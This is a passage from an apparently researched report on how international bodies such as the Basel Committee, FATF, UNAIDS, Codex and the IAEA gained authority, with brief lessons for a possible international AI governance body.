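In 1978 the committee recommended that supervisors assess a bank together with its foreign subsidiaries, so that the bank could not escape the rules by moving business to a less regulated country. An international agreement like this could also give supervisors more influence at home. A Swedish member who had failed to persuade his colleagues at home wanted a formal report to the governors to strengthen his case. The committee's first chairman, George Blunden of the Bank of England, had already said that members could legitimately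 use its decisions to strengthen their position with their own banks.

Countries applied the recommendation unevenly. The Netherlands and the United States adopted it early, but Swiss banks resisted because the method revealed that several of them had too little capital. Germany had no law allowing the method, so its supervisors relied on a gentlemen's agreement with the banks. In 1983 a European Economic Community directive turned the recommendation into law for its members.

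### The capital accord of 1988

A bank's capital is mainly its shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. After the Latin American debt crisis of 1982, supervisors worried that the largest international banks had too little capital for the risks they were taking. But a country that raised its capital requirements alone would put its banks at a disadvantage.

In 1984 Paul Volcker, the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, obtained a mandate for the committee to bring national capital rules closer together. Japan, France and Germany opposed the project. The committee's second chairman, Peter Cooke, gained authority to make recommendations that not every member supported. In January 1987 the United States and Britain agreed on a joint standard, which put pressure on the others to negotiate. The committee published a draft that December, and the governors approved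 the accord in July 1988.

Under the accord, international banks had to hold capital worth at least 8 per cent of their risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992. Risk weighting means counting each asset in proportion to its assumed risk. An ordinary loan to a company counted in full, so a bank that lent $100 million needed $8 million of capital. A home mortgage counted for half, so $100 million of mortgages needed only $4 million.

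In September 1993 the committee confirmed that G10 banks with significant international business were meeting the minimum, according to the BIS's *History of the Basel Committee*. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, reported that by 1999 more than 100 countries applied the accord, even to purely domestic banks. The political scientist Bryce Quillin stresses that the accord spread this widely without an enforcement mechanism or a systematic political effort to promote it.

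The members did promote it, though. From 1979 they held regular conferences for supervisors from about 100 countries. Drach reports that before the 1988 conference in Tokyo, a Dutch member called these meetings an "ideal opportunity" to win endorsement from countries outside the G10.

### A task force on trial

In July 1989, G7 leaders meeting in Paris created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to keep drug money out of the banks. It had 16 members: the G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries with relevant experience or concerns. They were to study how criminals laundered money, review what governments were already doing and propose further measures. FATF worked from the OECD's headquarters but was not part of the OECD (Congressional Research Service, 2005).

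In 1990 FATF issued forty recommendations on criminal law, banking rules and international cooperation. The next year its members began reporting on their own progress, and France, Sweden and Britain volunteered for the first reviews by experts from other members. By 1993 nearly all members had made laundering drug money a crime. FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), an anniversary history, attributes this to the recommendations and peer pressure. A 1988 UN convention on drug trafficking also required such laws, so FATF probably deserves only part of the credit.

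Some standards followed national practice. By 1994, 19 members of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) already required banks to report suspicious transactions, and FATF added this requirement to its standards in 1996.

FATF's members repeatedly had to decide whether to keep it. In June 1991 ministers extended its work for at least three years, and later mandates ran for five. In 2004 its secretariat said FATF would continue only "if its member governments agree that it is necessary", according to *FATF Under Review*, from a financial industry group in the Bahamas (BFSB, 2004). Ministers then renewed it for eight years, and for another eight in 2012. In April 2019 they gave it an open-ended mandate because they considered the threats it dealt with to be lasting (FATF, 2019). The early time limits probably made the task force easier to accept, since a government that disliked the results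 could refuse to renew it.

### Naming deficient countries

In 2000 FATF began publishing a list of "non-cooperative countries and territories", places outside its membership with weak controls on money laundering. It eventually named 23, and the last came off the list by 2007. Russia and Israel were on the first list. Russia changed its laws and joined FATF in 2003, and Israel joined in 2018.

FATF replaced this list with a broader review process in 2007. A country can now come under review if it gets poor results in an evaluation, does not allow timely publication of the results, or stays out of the regional bodies that promote FATF's standards. A FATF member or a regional body can also nominate it for review. FATF asks its members and other countries to apply extra checks to business with the countries that pose the greatest risks. If a listed country still makes no progress, FATF calls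 for countermeasures. By February 2019, FATF had reviewed 81 countries, publicly named 69 and removed 44 of those after they made reforms.

FATF cannot fine anyone, but foreign banks and regulators treat its lists as a warning. They may charge more to do business with a listed country or stop altogether. The figures come from FATF itself, and some of the countries might have reformed anyway. But the head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, writing in the anniversary history, attributed a "real paradigm shift" in her country to FATF's monitoring and pressure.

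### From a forum to a board

After the Asian financial crisis, the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors asked Hans Tietmeyer, the president of the German central bank, how regulators and international institutions could cooperate better. He recommended a Financial Stability Forum. The G7 endorsed it in February 1999, and it first met that April.

In November 2008, two months after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, G20 leaders called on the Financial Stability Forum to admit more countries. At their April 2009 summit, they relaunched it as the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which began work immediately afterward and received its charter that September (FSB 2009).

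The revised *Charter of the Financial Stability Board* (2012) commits members to implementing international financial standards and undergoing periodic peer reviews, but states that it "is not intended to create any legal rights or obligations". The Board makes decisions by consensus and coordinates the work of the Basel Committee and other standard-setters. It can develop standards itself where no other body is responsible for the subject.

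The G20 wanted the FSB to have a more lasting basis, so in January 2013 the FSB became a non-profit association under Swiss law (FSB). This gave it a legal personality separate from its members, but only under national law, so it still does not meet the International Law Commission's definition of an international organization. The change gave it no power over its members.

| | Basel Committee | FATF | Financial Stability Forum | FSB |
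|---|---|---|---|---|
| First serious proposal | Late 1974 | July 1989 | Early 1999, by Tietmeyer | November 2008, by the G20 |
| Agreed text | Governors' decision, end of 1974 | G7 declaration, July 1989 | G7 endorsement, February 1999 | G20 declaration, April 2009; charter, September 2009 |
| Entry into force | None needed | None needed | None needed | None needed |
| First operational act | First meeting, February 1975 | Forty recommendations, 1990 | First meeting, April 1999 | Started work in April 2009 |

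### How voluntary standards gain force

A Basel standard becomes binding when a country puts it into its own law or banking rules. The Basel Committee issues its guidelines expecting national authorities to do this, according to *International organizations*, a page by the Polish financial regulator KNF. The national regulator can then use its ordinary powers against a bank that breaks the rule. The committee encouraged members to use whatever authority they had for this purpose, according to *The Operation of Supervisory Colleges in EU Banking Supervision* (2021).

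Members then check one another. Between 2012 and 2016 the Basel Committee reviewed how every member had implemented its risk-based capital rules, and many members brought their regulations closer to the standard during the reviews. FATF publishes its evaluations and follows up on poor results. Officials who promised to apply a standard therefore have to explain any gaps to their counterparts from other members.

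Markets also create pressure to comply. FATF's lists can make it harder or more expensive for a country's banks to do business abroad. Quillin observes that banks themselves want to comply with the capital accord. The accord's single minimum ratio also gave lenders and investors a simple way to compare banks in different countries.

International lenders have also helped spread the standards. By 2004 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank were using FATF's method to assess countries' controls on money laundering. Their reports on national financial systems serve as evidence in the FSB's peer reviews. The IMF can also make a standard a condition of a loan, and a government in a financial crisis has little room to refuse. To get an emergency IMF loan in December 1997, South Korea promised a timetable for its banks to meet the Basel capital standard.

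One of FATF's standards has become international law. In March 2019 the UN Security Council required all states to make terrorist financing a crime, whether or not the money is linked to a particular attack. FATF already had this standard, but only the Council could make it binding on every state.

### Compliance on paper

In its third round of evaluations in the 2000s, FATF found that many countries had passed the laws it recommended without making them work. Some authorities lacked the capacity to use financial intelligence in their investigations. Some supervisors did not check whether banks were identifying the real owners of accounts. FATF called this a "tick-box approach", and since 2013 it has rated countries on results as well as laws.

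The results were mixed. By April 2019 FATF and its partners had assessed 75 countries under the new method, and 42 of them were rated substantially or highly effective at cooperating with other countries. But although FATF had required countries to identify the real owners of companies since 2003, none was highly effective at stopping criminals from hiding behind companies and trusts, and 44 per cent had the lowest rating for this.

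Banks can also comply with a capital rule without being safe. From the late 1990s, the committee let banks use their own models to calculate some of their capital requirements, and its second accord, in 2004, extended the practice. In its own studies, the committee later found a "worrying degree of variability" in how banks calculated their risk-weighted assets. A bank that gave its assets lower weights could report a higher capital ratio with the same amount of capital. During the 2007–09 financial crisis, many people, including investors, stopped trusting the reported ratios. The committee introduced tougher standards in 2010, and in 2017 it limited how far banks could reduce their requirements by using their own models.

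To avoid the risk of money laundering, some banks have refused to serve whole regions or types of customer, including charities. FATF considers this a misuse of its standards, under which banks should assess the risks of their customers. It also warns that people without bank accounts may turn to unregulated services that are harder to monitor.

### Rules for outsiders

Critics often object that small clubs write rules for countries that had no say in them. The officials who wrote the 1988 accord came from 12 countries, but more than 100 countries adopted it. FATF's first lists were harsher because they could damage the economies of countries that had not helped write the recommendations. *The Basel Committee and Global Governance* (2024), a paper on the website of the G24 group of developing countries, describes a wider shift of authority away from direct relations between states.

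Banks were often closer to the discussion than most governments were. Of the 50 early Basel Committee members whose careers Drach could trace, 13 had worked in the private sector at some point. The committee also consulted banks extensively while preparing its 2004 accord.

All three bodies have responded by including more countries. The Basel Committee has grown from 13 member countries in March 2001 (BIS's *History of the Basel Committee and Its Membership*, 2001) to members from 28 jurisdictions now. FATF had grown to 38 members by 2019. Nine regional bodies connect it with other countries, all of which can comment on draft evaluations. The FSB has members from 24 jurisdictions and the European Union, and it consults others through six regional groups.

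This answers only part of the objection. The regional bodies help countries apply FATF's standards and can contribute to its discussions, but FATF still describes itself as "the only standard-setting body". The FSB's regional groups can give their views, but FSB members make the decisions, and larger economies have more seats. A country outside FATF and the FSB now has a better chance of being heard but still has no vote on the rules.

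### Powers that members already had

The Basel Committee and FATF began by studying a problem or exchanging information, and later set standards and reviewed compliance, while the IPCC has remained a scientific panel. The difference lies mainly in who the members were. Bank supervisors could change the rules for their own banks or press their governments to do so, and finance ministries could propose new laws. When these officials agreed on a standard, they could start applying it without waiting for a treaty.

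These groups still needed legislatures to act on some measures. Money laundering is a crime only where national law makes it one, and Germany's supervisors needed new legislation before they could compel banks to report on their foreign subsidiaries. FATF's lists also depended on national power, because they would have harmed the listed countries much less if members had not controlled access to the main financial centres.

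Other features would work without such powers. Any group of experts can meet regularly, share information, publish reviews and set a date for deciding whether to continue. Microsoft suggests that an international AI body could manage emerging global risks as the FSB does. But the FSB's members include regulators and finance ministries, which can act on its warnings. Governments set up most members of the network of national AI safety institutes to test and study AI models, without power to regulate the companies that make them.

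## Organizations created by other organizations

Like the informal bodies in finance, the UN's joint AIDS programme and the commission that writes international food standards began without a founding treaty. Existing organizations created them by resolution. Neither can bind a state, but the food standards have carried legal weight since 1995 because a trade treaty refers to them.

### What a resolution can and cannot create

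An organization's founding treaty normally allows it to set up subsidiary bodies. Under the constitution of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), members can create a commission either by decision alone or by approving a separate treaty, which each state then has to accept. The treaty route takes longer but can produce a stronger body. The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission, whose treaty FAO approved in 1993, can set fishing rules that bind every member that does not formally object.

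A body whose only legal basis is a resolution usually has no legal personality, so another organization has to employ its staff and sign its contracts. Its money comes from its parent's budget or from voluntary contributions. It cannot bind states if its parent is the General Assembly or the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), because neither has that power. A later resolution can abolish it.

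### Why WHO lost its AIDS programme

The World Health Organization (WHO) started its Global Programme on AIDS in 1987. Other UN agencies soon had their own AIDS projects and competed with WHO for money from the same donors. The programme's first director, Jonathan Mann, resigned in 1990 after clashing with the head of WHO, Hiroshi Nakajima. An external review in 1992 criticized poor coordination among the agencies.

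Donors also doubted that a health agency, which worked mainly with health ministries, could deal with the social side of the epidemic. The reasons for a special programme recorded in ECOSOC (1995) included the disease's social and economic roots, widespread denial, and discrimination against people with HIV.

WHO's members took the first formal step on 14 May 1993, when they asked its director-general to study whether a joint UN programme was feasible. ECOSOC's *Resolution 1993/51* (1993) endorsed the request. Officials from six organizations then designed the programme: WHO, the children's fund UNICEF, the UN Development Programme (UNDP), the UN Population Fund, the cultural organization UNESCO and the World Bank.

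The agencies were designing a body to coordinate them while still protecting their own operations. Their plan moved leadership, strategy and technical guidance into a new secretariat. But in April 1994, according to UNDP's *The proposed joint and co-sponsored United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS* (1994), they were still discussing whether the secretariat would do most of the work or get the agencies to do it. Meanwhile, UNDP was planning to hire its own AIDS officers in developing countries. The working group supported the idea but said it could not yet judge how these posts would fit into the joint programme.

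### The 1994 resolution and the start of UNAIDS

ECOSOC endorsed the Joint United Nations Programme on HIV/AIDS, or UNAIDS, on 26 July 1994, without a vote. The text, in ECOSOC's *Resolutions and decisions adopted by the Economic and Social Council* (1994), called for the programme to be fully running by January 1996 and left the six co-sponsoring organizations to write the legal document that would formally establish the programme. They agreed on a memorandum of understanding in October 1995, which took effect once the heads of all six organizations had signed it, with no government signatures required.

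ECOSOC gave the board's 22 voting seats to states, divided by region: seven for Western countries, five each for Africa and Asia, three for Latin America and the Caribbean, and two for Eastern Europe. Five non-governmental organizations (NGOs) have seats without a vote. UNAIDS was the first UN programme to give NGOs seats on its governing board. The co-sponsors also take part, and together they recommend a director for the UN secretary-general to appoint.

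The memorandum, reproduced in the United Nations' *Coordination questions* (1996), shows how much the programme depended on others. WHO held the programme's money in a trust fund, employed its staff under WHO rules and could charge for these services. In February 1996 WHO cut the amount it charged the programme for offices and building services almost in half, by more than $1 million. The co-sponsors accepted no liability for what the director or staff did. They promised to build the programme's guidance into their own policies, but only "subject to their governance processes", so their boards could decline. All contributions were voluntary and could come from governments, companies or individuals.

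UNAIDS became fully operational on 1 January 1996 with a two-year budget of $120 million. By mid-April the agencies had formed joint groups covering 107 countries. WHO had lost its own programme, but its representatives chaired 78 per cent of these groups, so it still had a leading role in most countries.

The founding took 31 months from the World Health Assembly's request, more than twice as long as that of the International Energy Agency, which was founded by treaty. Six organizations, each with its own governing body and budget, had to agree.

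### The attempt to close UNAIDS

UNAIDS had always depended on donors, who cut their funding sharply in 2025. That June, its board approved a plan to shrink the secretariat and to consider later how to merge the programme into the wider UN system. The cuts reduced the number of countries where UNAIDS had a presence from 84 to 54, according to DevelopmentAid's *UNAIDS’ future in doubt as UN and agency diverge on closure plans*.

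In September Guterres, the UN secretary-general, went further and proposed to "sunset" the programme by the end of 2026 and move its expertise to other parts of the UN, according to Reuters' *UN proposes closing UNAIDS in 2026 as funding cuts bite* (2025). The proposal was a single sentence in a 45-page reform plan and surprised the board, according to Health Policy Watch's *With Future of UNAIDS in Question, Top Official Says ‘Very Difficult’*. The decision belonged to member states, and Christine Stegling, the deputy director of UNAIDS, stressed that this was only a proposal.

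The board reaffirmed its own plan in October and, in December, decided to set up a working group. Under UNAIDS's *Terms of Reference* (2026), the group's members served as individual experts, but governments, NGOs and co-sponsors with seats on the board nominated them. Such a group was unlikely to recommend quick closure. In its interim report in mid-2026, the group considered a smaller secretariat, a hub hosted by another UN body, and a merger, and rejected closure by the end of the year.

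On 26 October 2026 the UNAIDS board unanimously backed keeping the programme, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). UNAIDS will become a smaller hub for advocacy, coordination, data and support for affected communities, and its co-sponsors, now 11, will take over more of the technical work. The board's chair was to report the decision to ECOSOC.

The board refused to close UNAIDS but could not make donors fund it, and donors had already decided much of its future. *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that by the time of the vote, the programme had gone from 608 staff to 294, with only 19 in Geneva, and its secretariat had $85.1 million for 2026.

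### The Codex Alimentarius Commission

Food exporters in the 1950s faced different rules on additives, labels and composition in each country. A group of European officials and experts had begun writing a common food code, and in 1961 the group proposed that FAO and WHO take over the work. FAO's members voted that November to create the Codex Alimentarius ("food code") Commission. WHO's members approved it in May 1963, and the Commission first met in Rome the following month.

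Any member of FAO or WHO can join the Commission by notifying either organization. It now has 189 members, including the European Union. FAO and WHO pay for its small secretariat, and individual governments host and finance many of the committees that draft standards.

A separate joint FAO/WHO expert committee does the scientific work. It has assessed food additives since 1956, several years before the Commission existed. The experts estimate how much of a substance people can safely consume, and governments in the Commission then set the standard. Although the committee came first, it never became a standard-setter and still only gives advice.

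For three decades the standards were entirely voluntary. The Commission asked governments to state whether they accepted each one, fully or with exceptions, but many never replied.

| | Codex Alimentarius Commission | UNAIDS |
|---|---|---|
| First serious proposal | 1961, by the European food code group | May 1993, by WHO's members |
| Agreed text | November 1961 (FAO) and May 1963 (WHO) | July 1994, ECOSOC resolution; October 1995, memorandum |
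| Entry into force | None needed | No ratification needed; memorandum in force once the six agencies had signed |
| First operational act | First session, June 1963 | First board meeting, July 1995; full operation, January 1996 |

### How a trade treaty gave the standards legal weight

An agreement on food safety and animal and plant health took effect in 1995 with the founding of the World Trade Organization (WTO). The negotiators wanted to stop governments from using health rules as hidden trade barriers, so they needed a benchmark for judging which rules were reasonable. They chose the Codex standards for food safety.

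The agreement requires WTO members to base their food safety rules on international standards where these exist. If a country's rule conforms to the Codex standard, WTO judges presume that it is lawful. A country can set a stricter rule, but it needs a scientific justification based on a risk assessment.

Suppose Codex allows one milligram of a pesticide per kilogram of fruit. A country that adopts the same limit is fairly safe from legal challenge. If a country allows only a tenth as much, an exporting country can bring a case at the WTO and demand to see the science behind the stricter limit. If the importing country loses and keeps its limit, the WTO can authorize the exporter to retaliate with tariffs.

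The first major test concerned beef. The European Union banned meat from cattle given growth hormones, but Codex members voted in July 1995, by 33 to 29 with 7 abstentions, for standards that treated several of these hormones as safe when farmers used them properly. The United States and Canada challenged the ban. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that a country can base a rule on a standard without conforming to it, since requiring conformity would make voluntary standards binding. The European Union still lost, because it had no adequate risk assessment. It kept the ban, and from 1999 the United States imposed tariffs on $116.8 million of European goods a year.

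A similar clause in another WTO agreement covers technical rules such as labelling. Peru used the clause in 2002 to win a case against a European regulation that reserved the name "sardines" for a single species. Peru relied on a Codex standard that governments had adopted before the WTO existed, when the standard had no such legal effect.

The Commission gained this influence without any change to its own powers. WTO members accepted the obligation when they ratified the trade treaty, and the WTO's dispute system enforces it. The obligation mainly puts pressure on countries whose rules are stricter than Codex and restrict trade. It does little to make countries with lax rules protect their own consumers better. A safety body meant to raise the lowest standards would need a different kind of clause.

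Legal weight also made the standards harder to agree on, because governments had more to lose from one they disliked. Some decisions became very close. In 2012 the Commission approved limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner, by 69 votes to 67.

### When international officials design the new body

Like UNAIDS, most new international organizations grow out of existing ones, the political scientist Tana Johnson found in her 2014 book *Organizational Progeny*. Johnson collected data on nearly 200 intergovernmental organizations and studied the origins of several in detail. States rarely designed them alone, and officials from existing organizations usually took part in the negotiations.

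Johnson then asked whether their involvement affected what she calls insulation, meaning how well an organization's formal rules protect it from interference by states. In *Are states losing control to IOs?*, a review of the book, Busby (2015) explains that insulation covers voting, funding and oversight. An organization has little insulation if each government can veto its decisions and states control all its money. Johnson found that bodies designed with the help of officials were less likely to give states vetoes and other formal means of control. Her examples in *The Agency of Multilateral Organizations*, her summary at Duck of Minerva, include UNAIDS and the IPCC.

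UNAIDS fits the finding well. Its co-sponsors choose the candidate for director, NGOs sit on its board, and it can raise money from private donors. The IPCC fits less well because governments approve its summaries line by line, which gives each of them something close to a veto over the text.

Another possible explanation for the pattern is that governments leave the design to officials when they care less about the outcome, and demand fewer controls for the same reason. The officials' presence would then be a sign of weak interest from states and only partly a cause of the insulation. Detailed histories can help test this by showing who proposed a rule and who opposed it. For UNAIDS, the agencies' officials wrote most of the design, but ECOSOC decided how many seats each region would have.

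Formal rules can also give a misleading picture of who controls an organization. No state had a veto at UNAIDS, but donors could withhold money without anyone's permission, and private contributions did not replace the money it lost. Its rules protected it much better against a sudden decision to close it than against a loss of funding.

Another criticism concerns accountability, since unelected officials can shape a new body in ways that governments and voters later find hard to reverse. Johnson's *An Abdication of Global Governance?* calls for an open debate about whether officials should help design new institutions at all, because such institutions "change slowly and rarely die".

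Later research has weakened the second half of that claim. Mette Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found in 2020 that more than a third of the intergovernmental organizations founded since 1815 had ceased to exist. Maria Debre and Hylke Dijkstra reported in 2021 that organizations with larger secretariats were more likely to survive. Their finding supports Johnson's view that international officials matter. It also suggests that UNAIDS, which has lost half its staff, may find it harder to resist the next proposal to close it.

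## How crises enlarged the powers of existing organizations

While UNAIDS has shrunk, several older organizations have gained powers that their founders did not give them. The clearest case is the IAEA, which in 1957 had no inspectors and was allowed to inspect only the projects it assisted and those that states offered for inspection. In 2025 it carried out nearly 3,000 checks in the field and operated almost 1,400 surveillance cameras, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

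Organizations gain powers in three ways. A governing body can reinterpret the existing mandate, which is quick but cannot go far beyond the founding treaty. Members can vote for a new rule or programme if the treaty allows it. Or states can negotiate a new treaty, which can create almost any power but binds only the states that accept it.

Fischer observes that governments with advanced nuclear industries kept the IAEA at a distance in normal times but gave it a larger role when things went wrong. Crises have similarly enlarged the roles of international organizations in aviation, health and chemical weapons, although some crises changed very little.

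### The first nuclear inspections

In June 1958 India, with Soviet support, proposed that the IAEA's Board delay creating a safeguards division, which would carry out inspections, and lost by 17 votes to 6. Meanwhile, the United States was agreeing to let EURATOM, the atomic energy body of six West European countries, do its own checks on American nuclear supplies. Robert McKinney, the American on the Board, warned Washington that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". The EURATOM agreement kept the IAEA's inspectors out of most of Western Europe until 1978. It also gave the Soviet Union little reason to support IAEA inspection, since the country the Soviets most wanted to watch, West Germany, belonged to EURATOM.

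Japan gave the agency its first task by asking it to safeguard a research reactor that used Canadian uranium. The Board approved rules for that reactor in 1959 and, in January 1961, general rules for reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, which were mostly for research. Governments got at least a week's notice of an inspection and could reject individual inspectors or choose the inspectors' route. The first inspection took place in Norway in 1962.

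In June 1963 the Soviet delegate surprised the Board by supporting safeguards on reactors of any size. Fischer is certain that the main reason was Soviet concern about West Germany's nuclear programme, though better relations with the United States after the Cuban missile crisis may also have helped. With both superpowers in favour, the Board extended the rules in 1966 to plants that extract plutonium from used fuel and in 1968 to fuel factories.

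The United States then required most buyers of its reactors to accept IAEA inspectors in place of American ones. Nearly all of these buyers objected, but they depended on American supplies. The number of states with safeguards agreements rose from 11 in June 1964 to 32 in June 1970.

### Safeguards for whole countries

These early safeguards left most of a country's nuclear programme closed to inspectors. After France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, support grew for a treaty to stop more countries from building nuclear weapons. Ireland had proposed one in the late 1950s. Governments approved the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1968, and it entered into force in March 1970. It required members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The agency's largest gain in power therefore came from a separate treaty, and its statute did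 not change.

The staff had already drafted a model agreement and practised negotiating it with Finland. In 1970 the Board set up a committee open to all members, and it settled the terms in eight months. The United States and the Soviet Union, whose own plants the treaty exempted, generally pressed for strict inspection, while the main industrial countries without nuclear weapons wanted to limit where inspectors could go.

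Under the compromise, inspectors could take their own measurements instead of relying on national records. But on routine visits they could go only to agreed "strategic points" in places the state had declared. If the agency suspected a state of hiding material, it could ask for a "special inspection" elsewhere. If the state refused, the Board could order it to let the inspectors in.

Each country still had to conclude its own safeguards agreement. Japan and five EURATOM countries refused to ratify the NPT until they knew the terms of their agreements, and they won a larger role for their own inspectors. Their agreements took effect in 1977. By June 2025, only three of the NPT's members without nuclear weapons lacked a comprehensive agreement, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

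India, which had not joined the NPT, tested a nuclear device in 1974 and called it peaceful. The IAEA's agreements with countries outside the NPT banned any military use of safeguarded material, so a government could argue that a "peaceful" explosion was allowed. In 1975 the agency's staff got Spain to confirm in an exchange of letters that the old wording ruled out every kind of nuclear explosive. The Board approved, and later agreements stated the ban explicitly.

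A more ambitious idea from the mid-1970s was for several countries to jointly run regional plants for enriching uranium and reprocessing used fuel, and to keep watch on one another. The agency published a study of such plants, but no government took up the idea. Pierre Huet, who had launched three joint nuclear ventures in Europe, thought governments supported such projects only while profits were a distant prospect.

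### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Before the Gulf War, the IAEA inspected Iraq's declared nuclear material twice a year and found no significant diversion. At the Tuwaitha research centre, its inspectors could visit two reactors, their fuel stores and a small fuel plant. They had no routine access to more than 80 other buildings, some of which housed part of a secret weapons programme.

That programme had apparently begun in 1981. Inspectors uncovered it only after Iraq's defeat in 1991, when the Security Council gave the IAEA and UNSCOM far wider rights than ordinary safeguards agreements allowed. They found three efforts to enrich uranium, none of which used material that Iraq had declared.

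Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the Board in July 1991 that the agency could find secret programmes if it had information about suspicious sites (including intelligence from governments), the right to visit those sites at short notice, and the Security Council's support. The Board soon reaffirmed the agency's right to special inspections, which had been in the comprehensive agreements for 20 years, and agreed that the agency could use intelligence. In January 1992 the Security Council's president declared that its members would respond to violations the agency reported, but the Council never turned this into a formal commitment.

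North Korea tested all three conditions almost immediately. In 1992 it showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium and said it had separated plutonium only once. The agency's analysis of samples indicated it had done so several times. American satellite images also showed two camouflaged buildings that looked like waste stores.

Blix demanded a special inspection, and the Board backed him in February 1993. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the NPT. The Security Council merely "invited" it to comply. In 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze of the North Korean programme that put off inspection of the two buildings for years. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency had become better at detecting violations, but it still relied on governments to respond to them.

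### The Additional Protocol

In 1993 the IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2, which its staff hoped to complete in two years. They separated the measures that the agency could take under its existing authority from those that needed states' consent. The Board approved the first group in June 1995. It included environmental sampling, which inspectors had already tried in Iraq. They collect dust, water or other material and test it for traces of undeclared nuclear work.

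The second group became the Additional Protocol, whose standard text the Board approved on 15 May 1997. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2021) describes it as a legal document that the agency negotiates with each state. The state must explain what every building on a nuclear site is for and report related activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for enrichment plants. Inspectors can visit these places, usually on 24 hours' notice. If Iraq had accepted such a protocol, inspectors could have asked to enter the other buildings at Tuwaitha.

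During the negotiations, some EU governments objected that inspectors might expose commercial secrets and that only the more responsible states would sign. Governments were slow to accept the protocol, which was in force in only eight states at the end of 1999, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*. It took effect in most of Western Europe in 2004 and in the United States in 2009. In a 2021 resolution quoted by Hiroshima for Peace, the agency's members still described joining as "the sovereign decision of any State".

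| Step | What inspectors could newly do | Who had to consent | States that accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| First safeguards, 1961 | Check reactors of up to 100 megawatts | The Board, then each state for particular plants | 11 by June 1964, after the Board had removed the size limit |
| Extensions, 1964–1968 | Check reactors of any size, reprocessing plants and fuel factories | The Board, then each state for particular plants | 32 by June 1970 |
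| Comprehensive safeguards, 1971 | Verify all declared nuclear material in a country | Each state, as the NPT required | All but three NPT members without nuclear weapons by June 2025 |
| Reforms under existing authority, 1992–1995 | Take environmental samples and use intelligence to choose sites for special inspections | The Board | Applied to all states with comprehensive agreements |
| Additional Protocol, 1997 | Visit other buildings on nuclear sites and related factories | Each state, voluntarily | 144 by June 2025 |

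The Board may also find a weakness that it cannot fix alone. In 2005, according to the IAEA, it decided that it had exempted states with little nuclear material from too many checks. It adopted stricter terms, but each state had to agree to them, and 13 had not by June 2025. The agency no longer draws conclusions about whether those states are complying.

Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 but has not ratified it. It applied the protocol provisionally from January 2016 until February 2021. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. A year later the IAEA's Board ordered Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it (Dawn, *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks*, 2026). The vote was 21 to 3 with 10 abstentions, and Russia and China voted against (ExchangeMonitor, *IAEA Board of Governors passes resolution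 ordering Iran disclosure*, 2026).

In September 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said it had been forced to withdraw its inspectors. Apart from one visit to the Bushehr power plant, they had verified nothing on the ground in Iran for more than six months (Anadolu Ajansı's *UAEA Başkanı Grossi, küresel nükleer silahlanmaya karşı uyarıda bulundu*). This crisis reduced what the agency could do in practice, though its legal powers had not changed.

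Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes building an AI agency in phases and expects its early structures to create pressure to close loopholes. The IAEA's history only partly supports this expectation. Its staff and member governments did close loopholes, but the largest one, undeclared sites, stayed open for two decades until a war exposed it.

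### Chernobyl and Fukushima

After the Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until after Swedish monitors detected the radiation. Government experts met in Vienna that July and August and drafted two treaties in less than four weeks. The IAEA's members adopted both in September. The first requires a state to notify the IAEA and any country that might be affected if it has an accident that could spread dangerous radiation across borders. The second sets out how states can ask for and provide help, with the IAEA coordinating.

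The notification convention entered into force in October 1986, six months after the accident, and the assistance convention the following February. The drafters could work quickly because the agency had published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985, after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States. The obligations were also light, since the conventions did not set safety standards for reactors or let anyone inspect them. A separate Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994, but it relies on national reports and reviews by other members.

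After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Yukiya Amano, the agency's director general, proposed that international experts check one in ten of the world's reactors, chosen at random, over three years. Several governments resisted. The action plan members endorsed that September only encouraged countries to invite reviews.

Switzerland later proposed amending the Convention on Nuclear Safety so that countries would have to upgrade existing reactors where reasonably practicable. The United States and others opposed this, and in February 2015 the convention's members adopted a non-binding declaration instead.

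Both accidents were severe, so severity alone does not explain the different results. After Chernobyl, governments wanted prompt warnings from their neighbours and had to promise little in return. The proposals after Fukushima would have opened governments' own reactors to outside scrutiny and perhaps required expensive changes. By then, the earlier conventions had also met the most obvious need.

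### Aviation security and safety audits

In response to a wave of hijackings around 1970, ICAO's members negotiated treaties that required states to prosecute or extradite hijackers. In 1974 the ICAO Council added a security annex to the Chicago Convention, using its existing power to adopt standards. But at a conference in Rome in 1973, governments could not agree on joint action against countries that sheltered hijackers.

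Safety audits came about mainly through American pressure. In January 1990 a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York, killing 73 people. The United States then began checking whether other governments supervised their airlines to ICAO's standards. It restricted airlines from countries that failed, and from 1994 it published the results.

Many governments preferred an international assessment to an American one. ICAO began voluntary safety assessments in 1996, and in 1998 its assembly voted for regular, compulsory audits from January 1999. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, members approved similar security audits, which began in November 2002. By then ICAO had been auditing safety for more than three years.

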